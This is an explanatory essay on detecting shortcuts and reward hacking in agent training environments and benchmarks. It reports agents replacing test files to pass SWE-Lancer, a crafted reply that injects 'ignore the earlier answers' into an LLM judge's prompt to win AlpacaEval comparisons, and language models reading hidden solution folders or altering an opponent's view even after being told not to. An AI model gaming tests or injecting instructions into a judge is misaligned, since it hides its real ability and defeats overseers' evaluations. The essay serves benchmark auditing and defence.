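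In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, doing nothing scored best because an agent that doesn't play loses no points. The learning agents of the time may have been too weak to do better, so this result doesn't prove that the games reward inaction above good play. A skilled Tennis player can win points, but Bellemare and colleagues note that an agent needs fairly elaborate behaviour before it wins any. In Asterix, a planner that could look ahead in a copy of the game scored 290,700, which shows how far the learning agents were from good play.

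### Memorised moves and sticky actions

The original Atari test environment was deterministic, so an agent could earn a high score by memorising a sequence of actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with a program called the Brute, which records the sequences it has tried, repeats the best one and occasionally makes a random change to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had outscored the best learning method in 45 of 55 games.

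Their remedy, called sticky actions, makes the timing of the agent's actions slightly unreliable. At each step, the game carries out the agent's new action with probability 0.75 and repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. If the agent keeps choosing the new action, the chance that it still hasn't taken effect after three steps is 0.25³, or about 1.6 per cent.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
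|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN, which chooses actions from the screen, hardly changed. A designer could instead start each game after a random number of idle steps, but the game would still be deterministic after that, and Machado and colleagues report that programs like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would also disrupt memorised sequences, but it can ruin skilled play. In Q*bert, for example, one wrong jump can send the character off a pyramid.

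Sticky actions have no effect on a constant-action policy, because the previous action and the new one are the same. A defender that always restores, for example, would incur the same action costs with or without them. Designers therefore need to test constant-action policies separately.

### How well can an agent do without its sensors?

A policy can also do well without observations or memorisation. The open-loop walking robots of Raffin and colleagues, for example, repeat a smooth rhythm that suits the robot's body. Such a controller is quick enough to try before a long training run, because it has only about a dozen adjustable numbers, which a general search method tunes using the return of each episode. Tuning one for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, took two minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with 80 for SAC.

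Raffin and colleagues also reported scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best open-loop policy gets 1. A trained agent that scores below 1 hasn't yet shown any benefit from its sensors. In the one-machine example, following the alarm scores 2.6 at c = 1 but only 0.3 at c = 0.1.

### Agents that do nothing and replies that never change

Language-model tests have the same weakness if a model can pass them without reading the task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow customers to change. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the booking database unchanged.

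In τ-bench, an agent that returns empty responses passes all the impossible tasks, which make up 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed fewer of the airline tasks, 35 per cent, so the designers could have found the problem by testing an agent that does nothing. An agent that prints the entire database can pass a further 2 per cent of the airline tasks, because the grader only checks whether the right text appears somewhere in the answer.

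Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill, or couldn't pass even with it. Seven had graders that could accept a wrong result or reject a right one. In SWE-Lancer, a test of programming ability, an agent could score 100 per cent by replacing the test files with a test that always passes, even though the files were in a password-protected archive.

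The checklist also recommends writing a program that solves each task correctly, like the competent rule in the one-machine test, and investigating surprising results. While revising CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents passed one kind of attack every time. The agents were supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but they could contact it themselves. After the researchers blocked this, success rates fell by 10 per cent.

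Testing only a few obvious constant policies can miss a serious flaw. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested models that give one fixed reply to every instruction. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Fixed replies that simply asked for a high rating won less than 1 per cent of comparisons, so the judge looked robust.

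The researchers then wrote a reply that imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt. It contained an instruction to ignore the earlier answers, a new instruction to output nothing, and two empty answers. The judge treated these as the answers to compare. Because they were identical, it tended to choose the first, which was labelled as the reply's own. This reply won 76.8 per cent of comparisons after the benchmark's adjustment for answer length. Adding a prefix found by random search raised that to 86.5 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best verified model at the time.

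Zheng and colleagues tuned the prefix on a separate public set, so they didn't need to see the benchmark's instructions. They built the reply on purpose, so the result doesn't show that an agent in training would find it. But a designer who plans to train against a judge should still search for a constant reply that fools it.

### Searching for exploits automatically

Several audits in 2026 did this kind of search on a larger scale. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at Berkeley built an agent to exploit eight agent benchmarks. It scored 100 per cent on six of them, about 98 per cent on GAIA and 73 per cent on OSWorld, without solving any tasks.

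*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, a tool that automates such audits. It maps out how the benchmark works, scans it for known kinds of flaw, then writes an exploit and keeps improving it to get the highest score without doing the tasks. A high score proves that the flaw is real and shows how many tasks it affects. A low score is less informative, since a better search might still find an exploit that works.

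An audit should also check that the tools work as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examines the tools that agents call, and notes that most earlier audits examined the task files, the grader's decisions or the agent's claims about its own work. In the one-machine example, the designer would check that restoring the machine cleans it and that the alarm never sounds when the machine is clean. A similar check might have revealed that CAGE Challenge 4 drops orders without reporting an error.

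### Taking away the observations

After training, a designer can test whether the agent uses an observation by replacing it with a fixed value or with readings from random moments in other episodes. The second method, called shuffling, keeps the readings realistic but breaks their connection to the current state.

The table shows the cost per step in the one-machine example at c = 1. When the alarm is hidden, the defender always sees silence. The shuffled readings come from episodes played by the same policy.

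| Policy | Alarm intact | Alarm shuffled | Alarm hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore on alarm | 0.27 | 1.09 | 2.00 |
| Restore every second step, and on any alarm in between | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Restore every third step | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Always restore | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the cost doesn't change, the policy gets no benefit from the alarm. The second policy in the table uses the alarm but mostly follows a timer, so its cost rises by less than a tenth.

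A policy may score worse when a sensor is disturbed even if the task doesn't require that sensor. Raffin and colleagues disturbed one sensor of their simulated walking robots by adding noise, setting it to zero or fixing it at a large value. SAC's performance deteriorated quickly. But when they trained SAC with noise on that sensor from the start, it learned to ignore the sensor and still performed well, so the original policy was reacting to information it didn't need.

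Retraining without the observation takes longer but shows more clearly how much the observation matters to the task. In the one-machine example at c = 1, the best defender that can't hear the alarm loses 0.53 per step, so hearing it reduces the loss by at least 0.26 per step. If a retrained agent does just as well without an observation, training in the environment doesn't teach agents to use it.

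### Do the agent's actions depend on the state?

Records of ordinary episodes give a quicker check. The designer counts how often the defender restores after an alarm and how often after silence. A single number can summarise the difference:

dependence = H(A) − H(A | O).

H(A) is the entropy of the actions, which measures in bits how hard they are to predict. H(A | O) is the entropy that remains once the observation is known. The table again uses the one-machine example.

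| Policy | Restores after an alarm | Restores after silence | Dependence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always restore | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Restore at random on half of steps | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Restore every third step | 48% | 32% | 0.01 |
| Restore on alarm | 100% | 0% | 0.44 |

The entropy of the actions would be misleading by itself. Random restoring has the highest possible entropy, 1 bit, but ignores the alarm completely.

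The timer ignores the alarm but seems to respond to it. An alarm becomes more likely the longer the machine goes without a restore, so alarms tend to sound on the steps when the timer restores anyway. To rule out this coincidence, the designer can pause the simulation, switch only the alarm on or off, and see whether the defender's choice changes.

PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL*, a checklist for users of its reinforcement-learning library, recommends watching the policy's entropy during training, because a very early drop can mean that the agent has stopped exploring. It also suggests tracking each part of the reward separately, because an agent may settle on whichever part is easiest to improve. At c = 0.1, a defender that always restores loses 0.10 per step to restoring and nothing to compromises, while one that follows the alarm loses 0.01 to restoring and 0.18 to compromises.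 This difference in behaviour would not be visible from the totals alone.

### Comparing the reward with the true objective

The designer also needs a separate measure of whether the agent achieves the intended goal, because none of these checks shows that. Examples are the ground-truth score in Yawning Titan and the amount of service that users lose. The designer records this measure throughout training and looks for the point where it gets worse while the reward keeps rising.

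Averages across training runs can hide a shortcut that only some agents learned. Hicks and colleagues recommend training several agents with different random seeds, mainly to make the results statistically sound. Testing each agent separately would also show how often training produces the shortcut.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tried to automate the search for reward hacking with six detectors. Two compare the proxy reward with a measure of the true objective. The others flag unusual reward patterns, unusual sequences of actions, implausibly extreme scores and tampering with the reward calculation. Three experts judged that 21.3 per cent of 2,156 episodes contained reward hacking. Measured against the experts' labels, 78.4 per cent of the detectors' warnings were correct, and the detectors caught 81.7 per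 cent of the hacking.

Those rates imply that the detectors wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of honest episodes, so false alarms could outnumber correct detections if hacking were less common. For example, if only 20 in 1,000 episodes contained hacking, the detectors would catch about 16 of them and raise about 60 false alarms.

The study's design also raises doubts. It covers 15 environments, five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each combination, for 750 training runs in total. Its 15,247 episodes would allow only about 20 per run, yet the paper reports that hacking usually emerged between episodes 200 and 800. The researchers may have sampled episodes from longer runs, but the paper doesn't explain this. For the 13,091 episodes without expert labels, they counted an episode as hacking if at least three of their own detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this is circular and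 report accuracy only for the expert-labelled episodes.

Removing either of the two detectors that use the true objective lowered the overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.80 to 0.76. Removing any of the other four lowered it by about 0.01 or less. This suggests that the detectors work best when the designer can already measure the true objective.

The detector for unusual actions could miss some constant policies. It learns which action usually follows the previous two, then flags sequences that it predicts poorly. A defender that normally follows the alarm waits on ten of every eleven steps, so a defender that never restores would look more predictable than normal and raise no warning. Pan and colleagues' detectors, which compared each policy with a trusted one, were also unreliable.

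### Changing the conditions and the opponent

A routine that suits one setting may fail in another. In the one-machine example with c = 1, changing the chance of attack gives these costs per step.

| Policy | 1% chance of attack | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore on alarm | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Restore every third step | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Always restore | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 10 per cent, the timer's cost is about twice that of following the alarm. At 1 per cent, it is about 12 times as high, because the timer keeps restoring a machine that is rarely attacked. The designer should therefore test policies under easier conditions as well as harder ones. A stable score doesn't prove that a policy is robust, since always restoring has the most stable score in the table.

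The designer can also freeze the trained policy and train an opponent against it, as researchers did with KataGo. Suppose the attacker in the one-machine example can choose when to break in. If the defender restores the machine every third step, a break-in at a random time leaves it compromised for one step on average. An attacker that learns this schedule can break in just after each restore and keep the machine compromised for two steps. If the defender follows the alarm instead, the average is one step regardless of when the attacker breaks in.

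If the trained opponent does much more damage than the original one, the frozen policy has an exploitable weakness. Otherwise, the policy may be sound, or the opponent may have trained badly, as may have happened with three of Tseng and colleagues' attackers. This test also can't detect constant restoring.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

It is often hard to tell from a record of an agent's actions whether it cheated. Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by planting a shortcut and recording every use of it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a simulated file system to 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. The file system contained four kinds of shortcut, and the program automatically flagged any agent that used one. They tested 12 language models in runs of three consecutive games, and the models remembered the earlier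 games in each run.

| Planted shortcut | Average share of runs with a hack | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Read a hidden file with the solution | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Exploit a bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Read the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| Change what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

Averaged over the four kinds of shortcut, the rate was 17.2 per cent. A model's rate for one shortcut was a poor predictor of its rate for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had the lowest rate for bugs and the highest for changing what the opponent saw. The individual figures are rough. Only five games had planted bugs, with five runs each, so one run can change a model's rate for bugs by four percentage points.

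In a separate experiment with five models, hacking rates generally rose as the games became harder. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered them but didn't eliminate them. Three models also played ten games of Wordle in a row. Once they had used the hidden solution, they almost always used it again in later games.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, an August 2026 follow-up, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni applied the same idea to 89 programming and command-line tasks. They put each task's solution and tests in a folder called "admin" and recorded every access to those files. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5 per cent of tasks. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions cut this to 15.9 per cent, and an instruction not to open solutions or tests cut it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7 to 59.8 per cent with the general warning. It was still 16.3 per cent when the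 prompt told the model not to read the folder.

The recording is reliable, but opening a file isn't always cheating. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder tells agents not to explore it, but the note they print only explains what the files are for. Without a warning in the prompt, an agent could reasonably think it was allowed to read them. In one task, Claude Opus 5 read one of the files, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without it. In the text games, too, an agent might open a file out of curiosity, and a weaker model might trigger a bug by accident.

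Tests with planted shortcuts also miss hacks that exploit flaws the designer doesn't know about, so the measured rates are a lower bound on all hacking. These rates don't predict behaviour on other tests either. Among four models that took all three tests, GLM-5.2 used the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by violating the task's instructions. On EvilGenie, another programming test, none of the four cheated in more than 2 per cent of cases.

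A designer could use the same method in the one-machine example by adding an action that mutes the alarm and recording each use. If the reward penalises alarms, this would show whether the defender learns to mute them instead of removing the attacker.

### When a constant action is right

A constant or open-loop policy may look like a shortcut even when it is the best way to do the task. For example, when c = 1 and the chance of a break-in is above two-thirds, always restoring is the best policy, yet the environment fails the first test. If both values match the real system, raising c to make the environment pass would train a worse defender.

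A designer who wants an agent that can read alarms needs to include conditions in which reading them matters. For example, training could mix frequent and rare attacks and show the defender which it faces. Always restoring would still be correct in some episodes but wasteful in others.

The impossible tasks in τ-bench need similar treatment. Refusing to change a ticket that can't be changed is correct, so removing those tasks would make the benchmark worse at detecting agents that break the rules. The designers could instead report separate scores for the possible and impossible tasks. An agent that does nothing would get 100 per cent on the impossible airline tasks and close to zero on the rest, while an agent that tries to grant every request would do badly on the impossible ones. The designers could also require the agent to tell the customer why it can't make the change, which an empty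 response doesn't do.
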